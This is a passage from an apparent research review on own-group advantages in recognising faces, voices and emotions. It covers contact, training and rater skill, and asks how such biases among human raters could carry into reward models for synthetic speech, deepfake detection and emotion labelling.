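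Sauter's experiments show that listeners can have an own-group advantage without knowing which group a voice comes from. In the first, 30 Dutch students identified emotions in cheers, sighs and similar sounds from Dutch, British and Namibian people. They did better with Dutch sounds than with Namibian ones, but equally well with Dutch and British ones. They then guessed where each person came from and did no better than chance. Students who guessed better didn't have a larger own-group advantage.

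In the second experiment, Sauter told Dutch listeners that one block of sounds was Dutch and another was foreign, although both blocks contained equal numbers of Dutch and Namibian sounds. The listeners recognised the Dutch sounds more accurately than the Namibian ones, and the false information made no difference. Because all the listeners were Dutch, the experiment can't rule out that the Namibian sounds were harder for everyone to recognise. Sauter thinks this unlikely, because Namibian listeners in an earlier study had recognised Namibian sounds better than British ones.

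These studies establish an own-group advantage in hearing emotions. They don't show that listeners are also worse at recognising an individual speaker from another group, or at telling that speaker's voice from a synthetic copy.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main causes. The first is perceptual expertise. People see more faces from their own group, so they learn which features distinguish those faces. A common model represents memory as a space whose dimensions are these features. Other-race faces sit closer together in this space than own-race faces because its dimensions distinguish them less well.

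A second explanation is that when people see an other-race face, they register its race and encode little about the individual. The psychologist Daniel Levin found support for this in reaction times. People classify the race of other-race faces faster than that of own-race faces, and those with a larger difference in speed tend to have a larger memory bias.

The third explanation is that people are motivated to put more effort into perceiving those who matter to them socially. Some theories combine this motivation with attention to social category. In the categorisation–individuation model, for example, people attend to a person's individual features, rather than just their category, only when they have a reason to.

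The fourth explanation is the theory of emotion dialects described earlier. It applies to expressions and not to the recognition of individuals.

For faces, the pattern of individual scores favours expertise. If people used different mental processes for own-race and other-race faces, their skill with one should only weakly predict their skill with the other. Wang and colleagues instead found correlations between 0.42 and 0.70, depending on the measure. General ability or effort does not readily explain these correlations, because students who were good at recognising that two photographs showed the same man should then also have been good at telling two men apart. These two skills were unrelated for own-race faces, yet each predicted the same skill with other-race faces.

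The correlations do not rule out a social cause. If a habit of noticing race first lowered everyone's other-race scores by a similar amount, the people who scored highest on own-race faces would still score highest on other-race faces.

The results of a second task in the same experiment are harder to explain by attention to category. Students sorted 20 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. Each set showed only two men. Asian students made an average of 5.3 piles from Asian faces and 6.5 from White faces, and White students made 5.8 from White faces and 7.5 from Asian faces. Both groups of students saw too many individuals in the other group, whereas someone who registered only race should see too few.

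Changing the social categories has produced mixed results. *On the Other Side of the Fence* describes an experiment that arranged faces on the screen by university instead of race. Participants still recognised own-race faces better (average d′ of 0.68, against 0.52 for other-race faces). But Reyes and colleagues cite work in which experimenters randomly assigned people to a "red" or "green" personality type, and participants recognised faces from their own supposed type better. They also cite work in which people recognised racially ambiguous faces more accurately when they took them to be of their own race. Social categories can therefore create an advantage even when people have had no chance to develop more expertise with one group. They could add to the other-race effect even if expertise causes most of it.

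Prejudice doesn't seem to be a direct cause of the other-race effect. Across 14 samples, Meissner and Brigham found a correlation of −0.01 between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces. Screening raters for prejudice would therefore not screen them for the effect. The effect is smaller in minority groups, but this doesn't identify its cause, because explanations based on expertise and on motivation both predict it.

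For emotional sounds, Sauter's second experiment supports the dialect explanation over the motivational one, because listeners' beliefs about the speaker's group had no effect. That may not extend to faces, where group membership is easier to see. In one study that Sauter describes, basketball players and other people judged facial expressions, and their accuracy depended on whether the person pictured was presented to them as a basketball player.

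### Predictions for an unhurried rater

A rater comparing two outputs usually has both in view, can take time over them and has nothing to memorise. The four explanations differ on whether the own-group advantage would persist under these conditions.

If expertise is the cause, more time should reduce the advantage but not eliminate it, because the rater can examine more features but may still not know which ones matter. Meissner and Brigham did find a smaller effect with longer study times. The matching results also fit this prediction, since the advantage remained with both faces in view and no time limit.

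If the own-group advantage comes from attention to category, its size should depend on what raters are asked. "Is this the same person as in the photograph?" forces them to compare individuals and should leave little advantage, while "Which portrait looks more natural?" might leave more. Raters in the matching task were asked the first kind of question and still showed an advantage, which is evidence against a strong version of this explanation.

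If own-group advantages come from motivation, raters who set their own pace should spend less time on other groups, and good pay or clear instructions could correct this. The evidence on timing mostly does not show this difference. In Wang and colleagues' matching task, Asian students spent less time on Asian faces than on White ones, and White students spent about the same time on both. Zhou and colleagues found no difference in study time in their first experiment and a slight one in their second, 5.8 seconds for own-race faces against 5.5 for other-race faces. Raters paid by the item may behave differently from student volunteers. If they hurry, the results on study time suggest that their own-race advantage would grow, whatever its cause.

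Extra time should do little to reduce an own-group advantage that comes from emotional dialects, because replaying a clip doesn't teach a rater how relief sounds in another culture. Hiding the speaker's group should not help either, since Sauter's listeners had an own-group advantage even though they couldn't tell the groups apart. Hearing two clips of the same speaker might help somewhat, because raters could use one as a baseline for the other. With generated video, the advantage should depend on the style of expression rather than the race of the face. If a video model gave every face American expressions, Japanese raters could misread a face that looks Japanese.

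## Whether contact, expertise and training reduce the advantage

An employer that wants raters with a smaller own-group advantage could hire people who have spent time with the target group, hire people who are good with faces in general, or train the raters it already has. Nearly all the research on these options is about memory for faces of another race. Psychologists call time spent with another group "contact" and usually measure it with a questionnaire.

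### How much contact predicts

The main explanations of the other-race effect all predict that contact reduces it, but the measured relationship is weak. In 2001, Meissner and Brigham combined 29 studies and found a correlation of −0.13 between contact and the size of the effect, meaning that people with more contact had a slightly smaller effect. Singh, Mellinger and colleagues (2021), in *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?*, updated the estimate with 207 statistical tests from 65 papers and found −0.15. Squaring that correlation shows that contact explains about 2% of the variation between people in the size of the effect.

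That is little help in hiring. If an employer always chose whichever of two applicants had more contact, it would pick the one with the smaller effect about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming both measures are normally distributed.

The true relationship could be weaker or stronger than the overall correlation of −0.15. Published studies gave a correlation of −0.17 and unpublished ones −0.06, and when Singh and colleagues corrected for an estimated 26 missing results, the overall figure shrank to −0.05. But noisy measurement can obscure a real relationship. In the experiment that tested 129 people twice, their own-race advantages correlated at only 0.21 between sessions. The usual correction for noise divides by the square root of that figure, which turns −0.15 into about −0.33 and would account for roughly a tenth of the variation. This correction is rough because it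 relies on one experiment.

The kind of contact also varies. Singh and colleagues point out that people in a school with segregated classes, or a workplace with White managers and Black workers, have contact with another race but may not learn to tell its members apart. They therefore expected where someone had lived to be a poor measure, but it predicted the advantage at least as well as the questionnaires did (−0.19).

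### Childhood and adult contact

McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they did not account for when contact happened. They tested 373 people at Australian universities: White Australians, Asians raised in the West, Asians who had moved there as adults, and people of British descent, who were tested on faces that looked more southern European. Participants reported how many of their friends, classmates and neighbours at different ages belonged to each group.

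For contact at ages 5 to 12, all 20 correlations ran in the expected direction and 13 were significant. For ages 12 to 18, 13 of 16 ran in the expected direction, none significantly. For adult contact, 19 of 29 did, one significantly. The Asian students who had moved to the West as adults had been there for between one month and five years, and the length of their stay made no difference. Enough contact before about age 12 seemed to remove the own-race advantage, and contact with neighbours worked as well as contact with friends.

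Singh and colleagues also found a stronger relationship for contact before 18, but the correlation for adult contact was still −0.13 and clearly different from zero. The two results may be compatible, because in many places adults with friends from another group also had such friends as children, so a measure of adult contact partly captures childhood contact. McKone and colleagues chose samples in which adult and childhood contact were only weakly related.

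A study of people in three cities also points to early experience. *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces* (Zhou, Mondloch and colleagues, 2022) tested five groups of 24 adults. Participants learned six unfamiliar faces from everyday photographs and then picked each one out from sets of three. The table shows how much more accurate each group was with own-race faces.

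| Group | Own-race advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| East Asians born in Toronto | 1.4 |
| White people born in Toronto | 5.4 |
| East Asian immigrants to Toronto | 6.4 |
| White people in St. Catharines, a mostly White Canadian city | 8.1 |
| East Asians in Taichung, Taiwan | 12.1 |

Only the East Asians born in Toronto had no significant advantage. The immigrants' advantage was about half that of people in Taichung. Seventeen of the 24 immigrants had arrived as adults, and they had been in Canada for about four years on average, so contact in adulthood may reduce the advantage. But the other seven had arrived before they were 18, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

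Growing up in a diverse country does not always remove the own-race advantage. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested Malay, Chinese and Indian students in Malaysia, along with British exchange students. When faces were cropped to an oval, Malay and Chinese Malaysians still recognised their own group better than most other groups, and reported contact did not reliably predict the size of this advantage. But the groups may mix less than the country's diversity suggests. On a five-point scale, Chinese participants rated their contact with Chinese people at 4.6 and with Malays at 2.5.

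When Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with hair and face outlines visible, they found no significant own-race advantage. Performance improved mainly on other-race faces, apparently because participants relied more on hair and outline to recognise them. Raters usually see uncropped pictures, so they may have a smaller own-race advantage than most laboratory studies suggest. However, hair would not help them judge whether an edited portrait has kept the person's eyes and mouth the same.

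Stelter, Simon and colleagues (2022) provide the strongest evidence against a large role for contact at any age, in *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect*. Across six studies with 2,660 participants, they estimated exposure from internet addresses, home districts and, for 109 people in Hamburg, two weeks of GPS tracking. None of these location measures predicted the own-race advantage, nor did most of the participants' own reports of contact. In all, 4 of 30 contact measures were significantly related to the advantage, with correlations no larger than 0.08, and childhood contact predicted it no better than adult contact.

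These studies are limited in what they can rule out because some of the memory tests were very unreliable, and the GPS data recorded which districts people visited but not whom they met. The German participants in the larger survey were also 53 years old on average, so they had to recall their schoolmates from decades earlier, whereas McKone's participants averaged 21. Any effect of ordinary adult contact is probably small. Childhood contact probably matters more, but the evidence comes largely from small or specially chosen samples.

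### Teaching people to tell faces apart

Training can give people practice at telling individuals apart and immediate correction when they fail, which everyday contact often doesn't. In *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*, Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues (2009) tested whether this practice matters more than just seeing other-race faces. They trained 20 White volunteers in Canada over five sessions of about 45 minutes, each with eight new African American and eight new Chinese faces.

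Ten volunteers learned a separate letter key for each African American face and pressed "O" for every Chinese face. The other ten did the reverse. Both groups therefore saw the same African American faces, but only the first had to learn them as individuals. Each session had three stages:

1. Faces appeared with their letters underneath, and the volunteers pressed the matching keys. They started with two faces of each race and added one of each per round.
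2. After each round, the faces appeared without letters. The volunteers had to name them all correctly before moving on, and the computer corrected their mistakes.
3. Once they knew all the faces, they saw a label followed by a face and said whether the two matched. They then did the task with the face first, and finally with a one-second deadline.

The volunteers took an old/new recognition test before the course and again the day after it ended. Both groups improved. Those who learned African American faces as individuals scored higher afterwards than those who only sorted them by race, but the difference in how much the groups improved was not quite significant (p = 0.079). Among those who learned the faces as individuals, larger gains in recognition went with larger drops in a measure of implicit racial bias, although a correlation among ten people is weak evidence.

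Tanaka and Pierce, in *The neural plasticity of other-race face recognition*, tested whether similar training improved recognition of new faces. Their 23 participants learned either African American or Hispanic faces as individuals and sorted the other set by race. On faces not used in training, average d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.93 for the race they had learned as individuals, and from 0.49 to 0.79 for the race they had only sorted. The extra gain from learning individuals was therefore 0.12, which was not statistically significant. For comparison, the White Americans in Stelter and colleagues' large survey had an own-race advantage of 0.29.

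These gains may also be partly due to practice, because both experiments reused the same test faces before and after training and neither had an untrained comparison group. Neither tested memory for White faces, so they can't show how much of the own-race advantage the training removed. They do suggest that people can improve on faces they did not train on.

Singh and colleagues found a much stronger relationship in studies that trained people than in studies that measured everyday contact. The correlation in the training studies was −0.38, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. But it comes from only nine tests, some of them with babies. For example, Heron-Delaney, Anzures and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, trained infants before the other-race effect had set in. If face perception is more flexible early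 in life, the correlation will overstate how much training can help adult raters.

The gains from training may not last either. Lavrakas, Buri and Mayzner (1976), in *A perspective on the recognition of other-race faces*, taught White students to spot particular features, such as light eyes, in composite pictures of Black faces. A control group rated the same pictures for attractiveness. Both groups then tried to pick faces they had just seen from sets of six. Immediately after training, the trained students got about 12 of 18 right and the controls about 10. A week later, both groups scored about 11. But the training took about ten minutes at most, so the result is weak evidence of how long the benefits of a five-session course would last.

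The type of practice also seems to matter. Lavrakas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which White students were not helped by eight hours of describing other-race faces, but were helped by one hour of choosing between faces to avoid an electric shock. A lecture on facial features would therefore be a poor choice for a rater course.

The cheapest intervention would be to tell raters to look for what makes each face different. Singh and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which such an instruction reduced the own-race advantage and in some cases eliminated it. However, McKone and colleagues report that it had no effect on Asian and White participants in Australia. They suggest that motivation matters more where groups differ in social status, as in the United States. An employer could test an instruction like this at almost no cost, but it may not work everywhere.

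### General skill with faces

People who are good at recognising faces of their own race also tend to be good with other races, as Wang and colleagues' correlations showed. Trawiński, Aslanian and Cheung (2021), in *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, found the same among 53 White students at an international university in Abu Dhabi. Students who scored higher on a standard face-memory test recognised more Asian faces, as did those with more experience of Asian people. But they also cite earlier work showing that skill with own-race faces does not necessarily predict the size of the own-race advantage, so general skill seems to improve recognition of both own-race and other-race faces without reliably closing the gap.

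More skilled raters could still be worth hiring. The invented raters in the earlier voice example had a d′ of 1.68 for their own group and 1.06 for the other. If more skilled raters scored 0.5 higher on both and had no lean towards either answer, they would wrongly reject 14% of genuine own-group items instead of 20%, and 22% of genuine other-group items instead of 30%. But a reward model trained on their choices between real and fake items would still learn a larger score gap between real and fake for own-group items (2.7) than for other-group items (1.9).

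In Trawiński and colleagues' study, students with a more positive implicit attitude towards Asians recognised Asian faces less well. This was mainly true of the students with the best face memory, and the researchers suggest that skilled observers may evaluate racial features involuntarily. The sample was small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to screen raters.

The choice of test matters more. Trawiński and colleagues measured skill with White faces only. If an employer used such a test on a racially mixed group of applicants, White applicants would have an own-race advantage, and the employer could end up with fewer raters from the groups it already lacked. A fairer test would include faces from every racial group among the applicants.

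General skill with faces is also hard to teach. *Can Training Enhance Face Cognition Abilities in Middle-Aged Adults?* describes early courses on own-race faces that produced no reliable gains, including one that made people worse after 12 one-hour sessions. An employer would do better to select people who have this skill than to try to teach it. Results from ordinary students may not apply to professional face examiners or people with exceptional ability, whose advantage with their own group could be smaller or harder to detect.

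### Learning to read another culture's expressions

Elfenbein and Ambady found a smaller own-group advantage between groups with more exposure to each other. This may mean that people can learn to read an unfamiliar style of expression. But groups that live together may also come to express emotions more alike, which could shrink the advantage even if no one got better at reading the original style.

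Everyday exposure also gives unreliable feedback, because a listener who mistakes relief for sadness may never find out. A course could play clips of people who had reported what they felt and tell raters the answer after each guess. This feedback method comes from face training, and success with faces doesn't guarantee that it would work for expressions or voices.

### What an employer of raters could expect

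None of these experiments trained people who rate AI outputs, and most tested memory, which raters seldom need. This difference may not matter much for contact, since Singh and colleagues found almost the same correlation whether people had to remember a face for a few seconds or for minutes to hours. There is less reason to assume training carries over to rating, because the courses taught people to remember names for faces, not to judge whether a portrait looks natural or an edit is convincing.

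An employer could reasonably hope that a short course with feedback would modestly improve raters' performance on new faces from the group it covers, but could not count on closing the gap or on the improvement lasting without refreshers. A course like Lebrecht and colleagues' takes 3.75 hours per rater, so training 40 raters would take 150 paid hours for each target group. The cost could add up for a product used worldwide, which has many target groups.

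An employer hiring raters for experience would do better to ask where applicants grew up than whether they have recently lived abroad. Where someone grew up is still a weak guide to how well that person will rate, so the employer would need to test applicants on the actual task, using items with known answers from both their own group and the target group. Hiring only for general skill should reduce errors on every group but leave much of the own-group advantage in place.

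## Ratings of voices, faces and emotions by same-group and other-group raters

Premise 2 is that people show the own-group advantage when they rate the kind of material that AI developers give them. Researchers have tested this with synthetic speech, deepfake videos, social media profiles and online posts. None of the studies collected preference labels for a commercial chatbot, but some of the tasks closely resemble oversight judgments, and speech developers already train systems with scores modelled on ratings like these.

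### Listeners who share the speaker's accent

Developers usually test synthetic speech by asking listeners to score clips from 1 to 5 and averaging the results into a "mean opinion score". Research on how listeners' backgrounds affect these scores is fragmented, according to *MOS-Bias* (2026).

In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners rated 4,000 clips of 32 English speakers with ten different accents. The clips included 160 real recordings, and the rest came from 24 systems that either compressed and rebuilt a recording or cloned the speaker's voice. Listeners scored how natural each clip sounded and how well its speaker and accent matched a reference recording of the same speaker.

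| | Listener shares the speaker's accent | Listener has a different accent |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings: naturalness | 4.15 | 4.03 |
| Real recordings: speaker similarity | 4.86 | 4.74 |
| Real recordings: accent similarity | 4.83 | 4.65 |
| All clips: naturalness | 3.62 | 3.49 |
| All clips: speaker similarity | 4.12 | 4.00 |
| All clips: accent similarity | 4.24 | 3.96 |

For real recordings, listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave significantly higher scores for speaker and accent similarity, but not for naturalness. Their higher similarity scores were more accurate, because the reference came from the same person and the correct score on both questions was 5. These listeners may have heard the match better or, as Huang and colleagues suggest, been more generous towards a familiar accent. Pairs of different speakers could help distinguish these explanations, because generous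 listeners would score them too high, but the test had no such pairs.

When the researchers included the synthetic clips, the difference in naturalness became significant too. They suggest that this reflects "model bias". Most of the systems were trained mainly on US English and 19 of the 25 listeners were American, so the synthetic speech may have matched what most listeners expected. But the gap was almost the same in both analyses, 0.12 points for real recordings and 0.13 for all clips, and a gap of that size was harder to detect with only 160 real recordings. The results therefore don't show that synthetic speech produced the gap.

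The larger problem is that "same accent" mostly meant Americans listening to Americans. If the American recordings were clearer, or the systems copied American voices best, listeners of every background would have scored them higher, and the table could look much the same even without in-group bias. The study is therefore weak evidence for a rater-by-target interaction. The gaps are also small compared with the differences between systems, whose average naturalness ranged from 1.36 to 4.43.

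A reward model learns from raters' preferences between clips, so how listeners rank the systems matters more than their average scores. Huang and colleagues compared the naturalness rankings of listeners with different accents and found average correlations of 0.90 for South African speakers, 0.79 for American speakers and 0.52 for Welsh speakers. These averages overstate the agreement because they exclude pairs of listener groups whose rankings were not significantly correlated. One of the groups was a single Scottish listener.

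### When a foreign accent counts as unnatural

UTMOS is a widely used program that predicts how natural listeners will find a clip. In Huang and colleagues' data, its average scores for the systems correlated at 0.96 with the listeners' scores. But in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) found that UTMOS gave lower scores to recordings of Japanese speakers of English who had stronger accents. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with the speakers' proficiency, as judged by native English speakers, and at 0.55 after the researchers cleaned up the recordings, so background noise does not explain the pattern.

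Developers select training data with programs like UTMOS and also use them as reward models in reinforcement learning. A speech system trained this way could drift towards native accents even if nobody intended it to.

To find out whether people show the same pattern, Onda and colleagues recruited 160 native speakers of English and 160 native speakers of Japanese. They heard English sentences read by 20 Japanese and 4 American speakers. Each recording had four versions, a cleaned-up original and three that had gone through software that takes speech apart and rebuilds it with some loss of quality. Each rater answered one of four questions about the clips on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for the cleaned-up originals.

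| Question | Native English raters: American speakers | Native English raters: Japanese speakers | Japanese raters: American speakers | Japanese raters: Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural? | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| How human-like? | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| How natural as native speech? | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| How natural as non-native speech? | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

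Both groups scored the Japanese speakers lower than the American speakers on every question, so people share the program's preference for native accents. But the size of the gap depended on the rater. On the question "how natural", native English raters scored Japanese speakers 1.53 points below American ones, while Japanese raters scored them 0.90 points below, an interaction of 0.63 points. Both groups scored the American speakers about the same, so the interaction comes almost entirely from their scores for the Japanese speakers.

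All of these clips were recordings of real people, so the correct answer to the question about human-likeness was always 5. Native English raters nevertheless gave the Japanese speakers an average of 2.89. Asking about human-likeness did reduce the penalty for a Japanese accent, to 1.06 points among native English raters and 0.35 among Japanese raters, but it did not narrow the difference between the two groups' penalties (the interaction), which was now 0.71 points. The clearer definition seems to have helped both groups without making up for the native English raters' lack of experience with the accent.

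When raters were asked about native speech, the interaction almost disappeared (0.05). Both groups could evidently hear that the speakers were not native, but they disagreed more about whether the accent made someone sound less human.

Onda and colleagues suggest that Japanese raters may have been better at distinguishing an accent from a fault in the software. This fits with their human-likeness scores, which depended less on the strength of the accent (a correlation with proficiency of 0.33, against 0.43 for native English raters). But both groups noticed the software's damage about equally. The lowest-rated software reduced Japanese speakers' human-likeness scores by 0.57 points among native English raters and 0.59 among Japanese raters. The own-group effect therefore looks more like a shift in the standard raters applied than a loss of their ability to hear the damage.

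If raters judged pairs of clips in the same way, native English raters would favour an American voice over a Japanese-accented one far more strongly than Japanese raters would. A reward model trained on the native English raters' choices could learn the same preference.

This is the best evidence for premise 2 among the studies of voices, because both groups of raters heard both groups of speakers. However, the researchers inferred exposure to the accent from the raters' native language rather than measuring it, recruited the two groups through different websites, and used only four American speakers. They also started from real speech. A system that generates speech from text can add its own faults to an intended accent, and Onda and colleagues expect raters to find the faults and the accent harder to separate in that case.

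UTMOS's scores don't seem to reflect the ratings of native English listeners in particular. Its scores for the Japanese speakers correlated more with Japanese raters' human-likeness scores (0.51) than with those of native English raters (0.42). Two other programs also scored American speakers higher than Japanese ones, but one of them gave higher scores to Japanese speakers with stronger accents. Higher scores for native speech from such a program therefore don't by themselves show whose ratings caused them.

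### Telling real faces from generated ones

In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) showed 2,016 people in the United States two ten-second clips each from a public collection of real and deepfake videos. The participants thought they were judging communication styles. They also guessed each speaker's age and gender, and whether the speaker was white or a person of colour. Afterwards, the researchers explained what deepfakes are and asked whether each clip was real.

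The participants were right 51% of the time. They called 28% of the fake videos and 25% of the real ones fake. This gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.63, so they could hardly tell the two apart and were reluctant to call anything fake.

Lovato and colleagues reported how well each group's guesses about whether videos were fake correlated with the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They give 0.334 for all participants together, but their counts of right and wrong answers yield 0.033. White participants scored 0.052 on videos of people they took to be white and −0.050 on other videos. On videos of people of colour, participants of colour scored 0.086 and white participants −0.054. If each group said "fake" as often as participants did overall, white participants were right about 53% of the time for white speakers and 48% for others. Participants of colour were right about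 54% of the time for speakers of colour.

In Lovato and colleagues' study, only white participants were clearly more accurate at classifying videos of their own group than other videos. The results therefore don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that people were generally better at classifying videos of people like themselves. Participants aged 18 to 29 did better than older people on videos of young adults, but they also did better than participants aged 30 to 49 on videos of that age group, so they may simply have been better at the task. The researchers also compared many groups, so some of the differences they highlight may be due to chance.

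Paid raters would normally know they were looking for fakes. Lovato and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew this were right 66% of the time on videos from the same collection. The own-group difference might be larger or smaller among people who can do the task.

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the image generator can matter more than whether the rater and the face belong to the same group. The study tested 283 super-recognisers, who have exceptional face recognition skills, and 381 other people on real photographs and images from the face generator StyleGAN3. A quarter of the real faces and a quarter of the synthetic faces were non-White. Participants of every ethnicity tended to detect synthetic faces better when the faces were non-White.

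This is a main effect of target group. The generator may have made less convincing non-White faces, or the real non-White photographs may have looked more obviously genuine. If Gray and colleagues had tested only White people, the result would have looked like an advantage with *other* groups' faces. But they reported it only as a general tendency, without a statistical test, and most of their participants were White, so a small own-group advantage could exist alongside the larger effect.

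General skill and training made a bigger difference. When shown one face at a time, ordinary participants recruited online had an average d′ of −0.49, which is worse than chance, because they so often mistook synthetic faces for real ones. A separate group averaged −0.07 after about five minutes of training on common errors in generated images. Super-recognisers scored 0.02 without the training and 0.74 with it.

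Results like these can change with the technology. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, which works differently from StyleGAN3. Its 172 participants were right about faces 65% of the time (d′ = 0.85) and, unlike in the earlier results, did not judge fake faces to be real more often than genuine ones. With cloned voices, they were right only 54% of the time (d′ = 0.20). The participants included 91 Black and 53 White people, and the faces came from four ethnic groups, but the paper does not report an own-group comparison. One would be useful because low accuracy in older studies may have hidden an own-group advantage.

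### Moderators looking for fake profiles

Mink, Wei and colleagues, in *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, studied a task closer to an oversight judgment. They asked 695 people in the United States to act as moderators and decide whether LinkedIn profiles were real or computer-generated. Roughly equal numbers of participants were Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and 18% had moderated online content before. Each judged 18 profiles that counted towards the study, three of them from people of the participant's own race and gender.

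Participants who saw only a photo and a first name called 33.1% of own-group profiles artificial, compared with 38.4% of other-group profiles, a statistically significant difference. Participants who saw the profile's text, with or without the photo and name, showed no significant difference.

Mink and colleagues used only real profiles because they wanted to study false accusations, and they knew this would encourage participants to label some as fake. Without any fake profiles, the results can't show whether participants were worse at recognising genuine profiles from other groups or just more inclined to suspect them.

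The group shown in the profile mattered more than whether the moderator belonged to it. When shown only a photo and name, participants called 28.4% of Black women's profiles artificial, 34.3% of Black men's, 41.9% of white women's and 43.6% of white men's. This range of 15 percentage points is nearly three times the own-group gap. Some participants cited beliefs about AI to explain their verdicts. One thought a woman's profile was probably real because her braids would be hard for AI to produce. Gray and colleagues' results suggest that such beliefs may have been partly true of some image generators.

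Hiding the photos would make the verdicts more equal across groups but not more accurate. Participants who saw only the text called 43% to 45% of each group's profiles artificial. For Black women, the rate of false accusations was about 16 percentage points higher than with the photo and name alone. A platform that measured only the gap between groups could mistake this for an improvement.

### Reading emotions in other people's posts

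The laboratory studies showed that people also read emotions more accurately in voices from their own culture. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists the subjectivity of emotion labels as a source of bias in speech systems. A study of social media posts compares matched and unmatched raters more directly.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people in the United States to submit posts they had written and label each with all the emotions it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

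The researchers treated the author's labels as correct. Precision is the share of a rater's labels that the author also chose. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the rater also chose. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

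Same-group raters did slightly better, mainly because they identified more of the emotions. Both sets of raters labelled the same posts, so the difference can't be due to some groups writing posts that are harder to read. When the researchers scored raters individually, the gap was smaller but still significant, with an average F1 of 0.30 for same-group raters and 0.28 for others.

The language models outperformed both groups, although they are now several generations old. They were no more precise than same-group raters but identified many more of the authors' emotions. Same-group raters did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Replacing other-group raters with these models would have brought a developer's labels closer to the authors' own than replacing them with same-group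 raters. But Li and colleagues had too few posts from each combination of age, gender and race to analyse the groups separately, so the models may have identified emotions more accurately for some groups than for others.

Many posts contained few clues to the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others chose "neutral" for posts with obvious signs of emotion. Some of the apparent error may therefore come from the authors' own labels, which raters from the same group would be no better at guessing.

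The author's group can also affect accuracy for all raters. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analyses 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written about a specified emotion. Five annotators tried to identify the emotion after the researchers removed the word for it. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. Taking a majority vote lowered these error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%. The paper groups errors by the author's gender, not the annotator's, so the gap is not evidence that annotators were better at identifying emotions expressed by their own gender.

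### Anger in African American Vernacular English

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied 875 tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. About half contained many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English spoken in many African American communities. Three African American speakers of AAVE and nine people who did not speak it marked each tweet for seven emotions.

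AAVE speakers marked anger more often than outsiders did, although the stereotype in the paper's title might suggest the opposite. They also marked every other emotion more often, except disgust. Outsiders marked disgust more often in tweets with many AAVE features.

The n-word in a tweet was also more strongly associated with outsiders' labels (average regression coefficient 0.29) than with AAVE speakers' labels (0.17). Outsiders may have reacted to the word itself, while AAVE speakers paid more attention to how the writer used it.

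The AAVE speakers agreed with one another about anger more than the outsiders did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 compared with 0.50. They may have understood the tweets better, but three raters can also agree on a wrong answer, and the people who wrote the tweets did not say what they had felt.

Dorn and colleagues then tested several models that detect emotions. They used the AAVE speakers' labels as the correct answers for tweets with many AAVE features, and both groups' labels for the rest. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few or no AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets with many AAVE features as for those with few or none. The best-performing models usually agreed more with the outsiders than with the AAVE speakers, though not for love.

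This doesn't show that the models learned their errors from outsiders. A model that reproduced these outsiders' labels would have marked anger less often than the AAVE speakers did, so copying alone is unlikely to explain a false-alarm rate of 60%. A tendency to treat swearing as anger could explain more of it. The two false-alarm rates are also measured against different standards, because only one or two AAVE speakers labelled each tweet that had many AAVE features, while more people labelled each of the other tweets.

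### The own-group gap beside overall error

Four of these studies allow a rough comparison between the own-group gap and raters' total error. The last column gives the share of other-group error that would disappear if people rated other groups as accurately as their own.

| Judgment | Error on own group | Error on other group | Share that would disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of real speech (points below 5) | 1.20 | 1.56 | 23% |
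| Real profiles, photo and name only (wrongly called artificial) | 33.1% | 38.4% | 14% |
| Real and deepfake videos, white participants (wrong answers) | about 47% | about 52% | 9% |
| Emotions in posts (F1 below 1) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 6% |

The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little. The speech figures average the two groups of raters and use 5 as the correct rating for all real speech, which is a stricter standard than most people apply. Closing the own-group gap would leave most of the error in every row. If raters can't identify deepfakes or tell what an author felt, that is a bigger problem for a developer than the raters' demographics.

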